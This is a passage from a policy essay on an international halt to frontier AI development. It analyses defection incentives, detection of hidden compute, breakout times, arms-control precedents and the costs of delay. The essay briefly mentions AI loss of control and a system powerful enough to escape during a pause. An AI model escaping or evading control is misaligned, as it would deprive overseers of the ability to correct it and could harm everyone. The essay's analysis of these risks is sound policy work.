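If these figures are right, a halt could wait only a limited time for its exit condition to be met. On the earlier assumption that solving alignment will take between 3 and 100 years, with the solution equally likely to arrive in each doubling of the time taken, the chance of a solution within 13 years is about 41%, and within 30 years about 66%. The plan to raise a generation of more intelligent researchers, which took 45 years in the earlier example, would finish too late in every row of the table. It would finish in time only if methods improved about as slowly as in the top row and governments froze consumer chips too.

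## Whether states would keep complying as the gains from breaking out grow

Inspectors can only check data centres that governments let them into, so a halt also depends on its signatories continuing to want it. *Defection* means breaking a halt, openly or in secret, while others keep to it. Defection becomes more tempting the longer a halt lasts. Overhang increases the gain, because a state that breaks a ten-year halt can use ten years of better chips and methods at once. More states become able to make that gain as the computing needed for a forbidden model falls. And if the exit condition starts to look unreachable, a government that wants advanced AI can no longer expect to get it lawfully by waiting.

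### When cheating in secret pays

Suppose a government would gain G from a secret project that nobody discovered, and would suffer a penalty L if somebody did. If the chance of detection is p, cheating doesn't pay as long as

(1 − p) × G < p × L.

If inspectors catch 90% of secret projects, a state is tempted to start one only when the gain from succeeding is more than nine times the penalty for being caught, but if they catch half, the gain only has to exceed the penalty.

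To deter secret projects, the detection rate has to stay above G ÷ (G + L), where G is the gain from an undetected project and L is the penalty for a detected one. If the gain and the penalty are equal when the halt begins, inspectors have to catch more than half of all secret projects. If the gain then doubles every two years and the penalty stays the same, they have to catch more than 80% after four years and 94% after eight. If the exit stalls, states also no longer risk losing a place in a lawful restart. If that risk made up half the penalty, the required rate after eight years would be 97%.

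Rates that high would be hard to guarantee. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a state would struggle to hide a site with the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips, but that nobody could rule one out with full confidence. They estimate that about a million AI chips are unaccounted for, which puts a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

Electricity use helps reveal hidden computing sites, though less each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, after about five and a half years, a site with the same computing power would draw less than 10 megawatts, the smallest load that satellites can reliably detect. A halt that also stopped factories from making better chips would prevent most of this decline in power use.

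The condition assumes that other governments can still impose the penalty once they find the project. They might not be able to if the project has already produced a superintelligence that obeys its makers, so they have to detect the project early enough to act.

### Breakout time

*Breakout time* is how long a state would need to build what an agreement forbids, once it had decided to break the agreement. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy. The 2015 deal with Iran limited the country's centrifuges and uranium so that it would need about a year, instead of two or three months, to produce enough material for one bomb. Other governments would have had that year to notice and respond. (The United States left the deal in 2018.)

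Breakout time for AI depends heavily on how many chips a state can use. Assume again that a dangerous model would take 100 times as much compute as OpenAI's Astra, and that Astra took five months on 100,000 chips. A hidden cluster of a million chips would then need about four years. A country that openly seized ten million chips in its own legal data centres, about half the world's stock, would need five months.

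If methods improved threefold a year for three years, those times would fall to about two months and less than a week. If methods improved only 1.3-fold a year over the same period, the times would be just under two years and about ten weeks. Preparation and failed attempts would add to all these figures. Even so, a country that wanted to keep its legal data centres running could be much closer to a forbidden model than one with only a secret site.

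*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) points out that agreements relying on inspection alone could unravel suddenly, because the parties would still own large amounts of unrestricted computing power that they could redirect to forbidden work at once. Aarne and Petrie propose building into each AI chip a processor that can block forbidden work, which would hinder even a state that broke the agreement openly. But a state that found a way around the processor might gain a bigger lead than it would under inspection alone, because its rivals' chips would still be restricted.

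The parties could instead limit how many chips each country keeps running. On the figures above, a country with about four million chips would need a year for the dangerous run. For the run to still take a year after three years of threefold annual progress, the parties would have to cut the number to about 150,000, or to about 1.9 million at the slower rate. In the first case, companies selling today's models would lose most of their computing power, which would give their governments another reason to leave the agreement.

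### More states that could break out

Suppose each state able to train a forbidden model has a 1% chance of breaking the halt in any given year. With two such states, the halt has a 67% chance of surviving 20 years (0.99⁴⁰). With ten, it has a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰). If the number of such states rose steadily from two to ten over those 20 years, the chance would be about 30%.

These figures assume that the risk is constant and the same for every state, that states decide independently, and that a single breach ends the halt. In practice, one government's suspicions could lead several to break out together. If the average risk per state stays the same, this makes the halt more likely to survive, because when breaches happen together, there are more scenarios with no breach. A large coalition might also survive the departure of a weak member.

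The 1% figure is also a guess. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has had one withdrawal in roughly 9,000 country-years of membership, or about 0.01% a year, though most members never had both the means and the desire to build a bomb. If ten capable states each had a 0.1% yearly chance of breaking an AI halt, the halt would have an 82% chance of lasting 20 years. So keeping the temptation low could matter as much as limiting the number of capable states.

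### When self-interest favours a halt

Aarne and Petrie model two rival powers that have agreed to restrain AI development. They set the value of continued cooperation to each at 1. If one cheats, the other eventually finds out and a race begins. Winning the race is worth U, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. Neither side gains by cheating if

U × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × cheat's chance of winning < 1.

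In Aarne and Petrie's example, winning is worth 1.5 and the race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. A government would then need a better than 74% chance of winning for cheating to be worthwhile. They think quick detection would keep the chance nearer 50%. But if overhang raised the value of winning to 2, a 56% chance would be enough.

Progress in safety research can also weaken the agreement. If it halved the risk of catastrophe to 5% and winning was still worth 1.5, breaking out would be worthwhile at a 70% chance of winning, down from 74%. A halt could therefore become slightly harder to maintain as it neared its exit condition. In the model, defeat by a rival is no better than extinction. Aarne and Petrie admit that a more realistic assumption could make cheating more tempting.

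In a May 2026 paper, Roussel and colleagues ask whether states might stop out of self-interest. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing improves a state's chance of reaching superintelligence first, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the system. A safe win is worth 1. If the winner takes everything, a safe loss is worth 0, and a loss of control reduces both states' payoffs by C.

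The formulas in the appendix show how large C has to be. If two equally capable states are fairly confident that superintelligence is possible, and the winner takes everything, racing while the other pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

| Cost of losing control, compared with the value of winning | What the two states do |
|---|---|
| Less than about 1.6 times | Both race |
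| Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race |
| More than about 8.9 times | Both pause, whatever they expect |

Diplomacy and inspection matter most in the middle case, because both states prefer a mutual pause but neither wants to be the only one that stops. The thresholds fall if states are less sure who would win or if winning brings less of an advantage. For example, they fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 if a safe loss is worth 0.3.

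A large gap between the states creates a different problem. If the leader would win 95% of the time when both made the same choice, it would have good reason to pause even while the other raced. Cutting corners would be the trailing state's best chance of catching up, so it would keep racing unless it thought losing control was at least about four times as bad as winning was good.

A government that takes extinction seriously might put C far above 8.9. But the outcome depends on what leaders believe, and Roussel and colleagues think competition still dominates, though they say the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people commonly assume.

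Several changes could turn a mutual halt back into a race. If research cut the danger of racing from 15% to 5%, the lower threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 2.9. Roussel and colleagues also expect additional capable states to make a halt harder to sustain. Their model has each state choose only once, but in a longer game they expect pausing to make sense only until another period of safety work is worth less than getting ahead of the rival.

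The model also assumes that if both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely. With equal chances of being that state, each values the pause at 0.5. If the exit conditions can never be met, neither gets that win. A government that valued an endless halt at only 0.25 would race unless it thought losing control was about 3.6 times as bad as winning was good, compared with 1.6 times for a pause that ends. But a government content with the present balance of power might value the halt at 0.7, and would then comply even if it had hardly any fear of disaster, as long as its rival complied too. An endless halt is therefore most fragile when a capable state is dissatisfied with its position.

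### What governments did under earlier agreements

Arms control offers some evidence about how long states forgo a weapon they could build. The table gives the terms of five agreements.

| Agreement | Duration | Way out | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | No lasting term | No treaty, so no withdrawal clause | The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years' notice, with no reason required | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone in 1936 |
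| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months' notice, over extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 |
| NPT, in force since 1970 | 25 years, made indefinite in 1995 | Three months' notice, over extraordinary events | Still in force; North Korea left in 2003 |
| New START, in force from 2011 | Ten years, plus up to five more | Three months' notice, over extraordinary events | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 |

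#### The test moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in late 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but promised to announce any resumption first. France, which had made no such pledge, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear tests. It exploded a bomb two days later and dozens more that autumn, including the most powerful ever built. A series that large takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers must have been preparing for it while the moratorium held. The Americans resumed underground tests within about two weeks.

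#### The naval and missile treaties

The Washington treaty allowed Britain, the United States and Japan battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3. Japan's naval leaders resented the lower figure and wanted parity. Japan followed the withdrawal procedure, but by the time it gave notice, its designers were already working on battleships almost twice the treaty's size limit. Britain had prepared too, and began building two new battleships the day after the treaty lapsed.

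The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty because it wanted missile defences that the treaty forbade. Finke quotes President George W. Bush's explanation that the treaty hindered protection against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". The Soviet Union, the other original party, had collapsed ten years earlier, and Russia could do little to penalise the withdrawal. Thirty years of technological progress had also made the forbidden defences look more achievable, much as an overhang would make forbidden AI systems look more achievable during a halt.

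#### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that the NPT's record counts against a similar treaty for AI, because five countries had nuclear weapons when it was ratified and four more have acquired them since. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and Finke notes that Israel probably had working weapons before anyone signed it. Only North Korea was a member. The article argues more persuasively that many American allies did without nuclear weapons because they trusted the United States to defend them. An AI halt would likewise need to offer something to states that could break out. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state that is behind could offer the leader concessions to make an agreement worth joining.

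North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 but reversed the decision before the notice period ended. It left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Some governments, including the American one, don't recognise the withdrawal and regard North Korea as violating the treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions were not enough to stop its nuclear programme.

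Iran may be the next state to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* reported in October that Iran's parliament was preparing to consider withdrawal, while the foreign ministry promised to observe the treaty for as long as Iran remained a member. Vesti Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reports that legislators have already drafted bills but are waiting for a decision by the state.

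In the Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*, the lawmakers say that the treaty failed to protect inspected facilities from attack and that supervision became "a tool for identifying and targeting" what made Iran strong. This is one side's account, and the board of the UN's nuclear inspectorate recently passed a resolution about Iran's own obligations.

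A government asked to declare all its AI data centres could have the same fear. MIRI's draft treaty allows "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes, against anyone trying to build superintelligence. These actions must be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort, but inspectors would already have told every potential attacker where the data centres were.

The NPT also shows that a treaty can continue when its members agree on very little. Its May 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without agreement, and experts thought the treaty's legitimacy had suffered (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). The conference deadlocked over Iran (Goodman, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, 2026). Six months later, members were still divided over disarmament, the spread of weapons and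 civilian nuclear power (Khotcholava, *The fault lines that persist six months on*, 2026).

#### New START

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February without either party having withdrawn, though Russia had suspended its participation, alleging American violations. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* reports that President Putin offered to keep the numerical limits for a time, but that the United States showed no interest because China was expanding its arsenal. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to avoid drastic steps for six months, but Kommersant describes the two countries as having no informal understandings or talks.

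An agreement between two powers became less attractive to one of them because a third was catching up. An AI halt that bound only the United States and China would face the same problem once other countries could train the models it banned.

### When a treaty has no exit

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a government can rarely leave a treaty that has no exit terms unless every other party consents. Even where the treaty implies a right to leave, Article 56 requires at least 12 months' notice. If one party commits a serious breach, Article 60 allows the others to suspend or end the treaty, though in a treaty with many members they generally must all agree to end it.

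Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform what they still have to do. The test is demanding, and in 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use the article to escape a 1977 treaty on building dams on the Danube. Hungary had argued, among other things, that environmental knowledge had advanced, but the court didn't consider such advances completely unforeseen.

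A government that wanted to leave an AI halt because alignment research had succeeded could lose its case, because the signatories would have foreseen that success and may have signed in order to wait for it.

In the same year, North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that it could leave only if every other party agreed. North Korea later resumed reporting to the committee that monitors the covenant. The lack of a withdrawal clause kept North Korea in the treaty but did little to make it respect civil rights.

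The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, though it accepts many of its provisions as customary law. In any case, no court could physically stop a great power's training run. Leaving out an exit clause would mainly mean that a government had to break the law to leave, which might deter one that cared about its reputation.

### Does an exit clause invite defection?

Opponents of exit clauses can point to the ABM Treaty, which the United States left lawfully and with few consequences. If reputation is the main reason to comply, as Finke assumes, a respectable exit removes much of the deterrent. Supporters can reply that a government determined to leave will do so anyway, and will prepare in secret if it has no lawful route. The test moratorium fits this view, since the Soviet Union gave two days' warning before ending it, while Japan gave two years' notice of its own withdrawal.

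But the five agreements differ in so many ways that comparing them can't settle the question. The NPT's withdrawal clause didn't produce a rush to leave, and governments broke or abandoned agreements of every kind when their interests changed. Withdrawal clauses seem to have affected how states left more than whether they left.

For AI, the value of a warning depends on breakout time. In the earlier example, a country with ten million chips could finish a dangerous run in five months. If that country gave the four months' notice Finke recommends and waited for it to end before starting, its rivals would have nine months to respond. Finke notes that four months is only at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements. A longer period would give rivals more time, but also give a dishonest government longer to prepare under legal cover.

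MIRI's draft deals with this by requiring a departing country to give up its AI chips during a 12-month notice period. Scher and colleagues say they found nothing quite like this in past treaties. The rule makes lawful withdrawal almost useless to a government that wants superintelligence, so it doesn't encourage such a government to leave. But it also gives that government no lawful alternative to cheating, and a government that had decided to race could refuse to hand over its chips.

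Scher and colleagues mention some stronger safeguards. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's large clusters, or chips could stop working unless several countries renewed their licences. Governments could also place their data centres in third countries, which could seize them. These measures would lengthen breakout time even if a government ignored the treaty. They would also let rivals shut down AI services a country's economy depended on, so few governments would accept them unless badly frightened.

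A reachable exit would also reduce the temptation to cheat. A government that expects to be allowed to build a more capable model in two years gains at most a two-year head start by cheating. If it expects never to be allowed, cheating could give it a lead that compliant rivals would never close.

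## What a long halt costs in benefits forgone

Even if every state kept to a halt, people would go without the benefits of better AI, which might include cures, higher incomes and protection from other dangers. Nobody can measure this loss, since it depends on systems that don't exist yet. But rough estimates of it show how long a halt is worth keeping, and how much the case for a halt changes if it never ends.

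### What people could still do

A halt on training would leave existing models in use. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, imagines a halt during which engineers could still adapt existing models to particular jobs, improve the software around them and run them more efficiently, while companies reorganised their work to use them better. A Semafor columnist claimed in July that today's capabilities could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped. The columnist gives no estimate, and says the full benefits would require more data centres. A halt on training could allow new data centres, but the data-centre moratorium would forbid them in the United States, so the moratorium would also give up some of the benefits of existing models.

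If the columnist is right, the benefits lost to a halt would be small at first and much larger later. Suppose existing models would add one percentage point a year to economic growth for ten years and then nothing more, while continued development would add two points every year. Output would be about 9% lower after ten years of a halt than without one, 26% lower after 20 and 59% lower after 50.

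### Putting a price on delay

Guthmann asked how much growth or capability a halt would cost per year, and wrote that he hadn't seen a great analysis of this. The economist Charles Jones has studied a related question, how much output people should be willing to give up to avoid a catastrophe. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. According to Stanford GSB (2026), that is more than the country's yearly output per head of around $86,000. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones calculates that if a 1% risk would materialise within two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to prevent it could be worthwhile. He notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the pandemic to address a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

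At the growth rates assumed above, a ten-year halt would cost the average American about $45,000 at today's level of output. By Jones's calculation, the halt would be worth that cost if it cut the person's risk of death by about half a percentage point. A 20-year halt would cost about $205,000 and would have to cut the risk by about two percentage points. These figures leave out the lives that better AI might have saved.

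A rough calculation in the forum post *How would you estimate the value of delaying AGI by 1 day* values a one-day delay at about $0.5 billion. If AGI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, postponing it by a day gives ten billion people a 10% chance of an extra day of life. The dollar figure is based on what GiveWell, a charity evaluator, thinks it costs donors to save a life.

But the same method can give the opposite answer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts deaths worldwide at about 170,000 a day. If AGI had a 90% chance of going well and then prevented all of them, a day's delay would mean about 153,000 more deaths in expectation. At the roughly $10,000 per life implied by GiveWell's figures, the loss would be about $1.5 billion, three times the gain. Neither calculation includes the safety research that people could do during the delay, which is the usual reason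 for delaying.

### Why Bostrom would once have waited ten million years

More than 20 years earlier, Bostrom (2003) had considered a far larger loss in *Astronomical Waste*. He assumed that an advanced civilisation could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and that each of its roughly 10¹³ stars could support ten billion people. On those assumptions, every second of delay in settling it would lose the chance of more than ten trillion human lives.

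Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly, even though the argument seems to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny part of the time available, whereas extinction would waste all of it. If the future lasts a billion years and each year is worth the same, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of about ten million years, or one percent of that time. Bostrom says "over 10 million years" because the future could last longer than a billion years.

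He assumed that the future lives would be worth living, that each life counts fully no matter how many others there are, and that a good thing is worth as much in the distant future as it is today. He thought people could partly relax the last two assumptions and still consider the loss of these lives enormous.

Matthew Barnett's four objections to this argument, discussed earlier, have different effects. If each addition to a civilisation's resources adds less value than the last, the distant future matters less compared with people alive today, but that isn't a reason to hurry for the future's sake. Losing the last 1% of resources would then reduce total value by less than 1%, while a 1% chance of extinction would still reduce expected value by 1%.

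If people now alive aren't replaceable, the deaths of billions of them during a long wait are a serious loss even if an equally happy population follows. This objection applies to waits of ordinary length, and Bostrom's later paper is largely about its consequences.

Barnett's worry that human values could be lost during a halt is persuasive if the halt lasts a million years but much less so if it lasts 20, unless enforcing it required the police state he feared.

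His last objection was to valuing the distant future as highly as the present. Even a slight discount greatly shortens the delay that can be justified. If people value each year 1% less than the one before, a one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk justifies a delay of only about one year. At 0.1%, it justifies about ten. A constant yearly risk of extinction from other causes has the same mathematical effect, since it makes people less likely to be alive in each later year. It therefore matters even to the many philosophers who think it is wrong to care less about people merely because they live later. If safe superintelligence would remove that risk, Carlsmith's estimate of 0.1% a year would cut the ten million years to ten.

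### A break-even for people alive today

Suppose we count only people alive today. Each day 170,000 people die, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose also that superintelligence would prevent all these deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly.

If the risk of catastrophe is 20% today, each person has an 80% chance of surviving an immediate launch. If everyone waits a year, 0.75% of them die before the launch, and the rest need an 80.6% chance of surviving it (0.80 ÷ 0.9925) to keep the whole group's chance at 80%. So a year's delay is worth it to them if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. If the risk starts close to zero, the required cut is close to 0.75 points.

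The next table extends this to longer waits, keeping the death rate constant.

| Wait | People alive today who die first | Highest acceptable risk afterwards, if it is 20% today | Highest acceptable risk afterwards, if it is 50% today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.75% | 19.4% | 49.6% |
| 10 years | 7% | 14% | 46% |
| 50 years | 31% | Even zero is not enough | 27% |

If the risk today is 20%, a 50-year wait would leave people now alive worse off, even if it removed the risk completely. Today's death rate understates how many of them would die during the wait, because the rate will rise as they age. The median person is a little over 30 and would be over 80 by the end, so about half of today's population would probably have died. Completely removing even a 50% risk would then only offset those deaths.

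The answer changes a lot if superintelligence would save few of these people. If it would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay would be less than 0.08 percentage points. If it would give everyone ten more years of life, each person who died waiting would lose ten years, while the average person would lose about 50 in a catastrophe (the 40 they can expect now plus the extra ten). A year's delay would then need to cut the risk by about 0.15 points to break even.

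Counting future generations also favours waiting. If a catastrophe would prevent ten future lives for every person now alive, reducing the risk protects 11 times as many lives, and the break-even reduction in risk falls to about 0.07 percentage points a year. If future populations are as vast as *Astronomical Waste* describes, deaths during the wait hardly affect the decision, and the main reason not to wait longer is the chance of going extinct from something else in the meantime.

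### Bostrom's 2026 model

Bostrom's new paper also considers only people now alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette. People can expect to live about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching now would increase life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

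People can usually choose to wait, though, and the risk may fall while they do. Let p be the risk today, r the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ the present death rate and m₁ the death rate after success. The best wait in Bostrom's basic model is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

or no wait at all if this is negative. People do best to launch when the survival chances that another year of research would add no longer make up for the deaths in that year.

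Bostrom sets the death rate at 2.5% a year so that the average person has 40 years left. This rate is more than three times the share of people who actually die each year, so it overstates the loss from short waits. A constant rate of 0.75% fits the next few years better but would imply that people have 133 years left on average. The table compares the best waits given in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with those the same formula gives at 0.75%.

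| Risk today | How much research cuts the remaining risk each year | Best wait at 2.5% | Best wait at 0.75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 26 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

For the longest waits, the right answer is probably between the last two columns, because death rates rise as today's population ages. In some rows, Bostrom's choice of death rate determines whether a ten-year halt looks foolish or sensible, but no row supports a 50-year halt.

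The results also depend on how people value later years. In Bostrom's basic model, launching at once is best if the risk starts at 50% and research lowers it by only 1% a year. If people value each year 3% less than the last, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after success would also be twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

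He is more confident about when to wait. He expects research to progress fastest once developers have a system capable of AGI in the laboratory, because they can then study it directly and use it in the research. In most of his scenarios, people do best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying the system widely. His reasoning weighs against a halt that begins now, but not against every pause. Plan A's pause, which starts once AI matches top human experts, is closer to what he recommends. The main risk of his approach is that a system powerful enough to study might also be powerful enough to escape, in which case the pause would start too late.

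Bostrom also compares fixed waits with waits that depend on repeated safety tests. In one scenario, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 but slightly raises the risk at launch. In another, it lengthens the wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the risk from 20% to 17%. People do better on his measure with tests in both cases, because the launch can come early if a system keeps passing and be delayed if it keeps failing. That favours an exit condition over a fixed date, but only if whoever decides will act on the results.

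### Do people care only about their own survival?

The strongest objections came from readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong. One argued that a calculation based only on years and quality of life ignores ordinary people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. For someone with these preferences, everyone dying of old age while their grandchildren live on is much better than everyone dying at once. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the narrow view all things considered, but thought its implications were worth working out because it might be one part of a more plausible view.

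Another reader pointed out that the paper compares long life with death but leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Including them would increase the estimated harm of a failed launch and make longer waits worthwhile.

A third complained that Bostrom gives no estimate of the chance that medicine will extend lives without superintelligence, though he accepts that it would matter. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he writes, waiting 50 years might lead to no more deaths than waiting ten years does now. A halt that allowed existing AI to speed up medical research could therefore reduce the number of deaths that result from prolonging it, although Bostrom expects clinical trials to slow any gains.

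Bostrom's results also mean that people will disagree about when a halt should end, even if they agree about the risk. Someone who is 80 or seriously ill gains most from an early launch, while a healthy 25-year-old has time to wait for a safer one. He adds that giving extra weight to the worst-off, many of whom are sick or poor, would generally shorten the wait.

### When waiting stops buying safety

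During a useful delay, people forgo benefits in return for a lower risk. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% over the next year, 5% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that. A risk that starts at 20% falls to about 8% after 6.3 years. Waiting another year lowers it by only 0.16 percentage points, and about 0.75% of people alive die during that year. If research then stopped finding anything new, as many people would die in each further year of waiting, but the risk would no longer fall.

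Supporters of a halt that continues past that point can no longer justify it by saying it makes superintelligence safer. They would have to show that the remaining risk is worse than never having the technology. People who expect almost certain extinction, or who see little benefit in superintelligence, could reasonably prefer never to build it. But this is the argument for a permanent ban, and people who accepted a temporary pause haven't necessarily accepted it.

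Permanence also matters more if future generations count. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, writers often use the phrase for what is lost by never expanding into space, though Bostrom used it for what is lost by expanding later. His 2003 paper counts as existential catastrophes both extinction and anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. So the argument that makes a ten-million-year delay look like a small loss could make a permanent halt look almost as bad as extinction, depending on how much people could achieve without superintelligence. They might still cure diseases and settle other planets, only more slowly.

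Suppose a 50-year halt would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 5%, but might never end. If a future without superintelligence is worth 30% as much as a good future with it, the halt is better than launching now as long as its chance of becoming permanent is below 23%. If a future without superintelligence is worth 60% as much, that chance must be below 43%. If it is worth more than 80% as much, the halt is better even if it is certain to be permanent. People who disagree about a long halt may therefore disagree more about how good life could be without superintelligence than about AI risk.

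Bostrom lists a "de facto permaban" among the ways a pause could backfire. He thinks an international prohibition is especially likely to become permanent, because development couldn't continue anywhere else. The tight enforcement that makes a halt effective would also remove the competition that might otherwise end it.

### When is an unused option worth nothing?

Supporters of a halt have a good reply to all these calculations, which is that people can end a halt later but can't undo extinction. While the halt lasts, people keep the option of building superintelligence and can learn more before deciding. Even a government that thinks launching is slightly better on present evidence might do well to wait if it expects to know much more in five years.

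The option to resume AI development later can be valuable even if nobody ever uses it. If a government is prepared to lift the halt on good evidence, keeping the option open is sensible even if the evidence stays bad. The option is worthless if no evidence could change officials' decision, as would be the case if the exit condition were impossible to meet. It is also worthless if people have lost the ability to restart development by the time they want to.

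An option can be used only if all of these things go right. Suppose there is a 60% chance that researchers find a safe method, a 50% chance that officials then accept it and a 70% chance that an industry can still be restarted. The chance of superintelligence arriving by this route is then only 21%. If officials would never accept any method, the chance is zero, however good the research. The halt would still protect people from extinction, but no more than an openly permanent ban would.

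A temporary halt could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom describes how people can keep postponing something they intend to do, like a swimmer who means to get into cold water but balks at the edge each time. A government could do the same with superintelligence, because the danger of launching is immediate while many of the benefits come later. The delay could also continue even if everyone acts consistently. If the people deciding are always healthy enough to wait, each group may choose to wait a few decades, and by then a new group with its own reasons for waiting will have replaced it.

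Bostrom thinks competition would normally prevent this, but he worries about an international body with broad discretion over timing. If such a body published at each review what evidence would change its position, as suggested earlier for MIRI's council, the next officials would have to explain why that evidence was no longer enough.

The option to build superintelligence later is also worth less each year to people who may not live to see it used. A 30-year halt is effectively permanent for a 75-year-old, who would give up almost any chance of benefiting from superintelligence. She may still think it right to wait for her grandchildren's sake.
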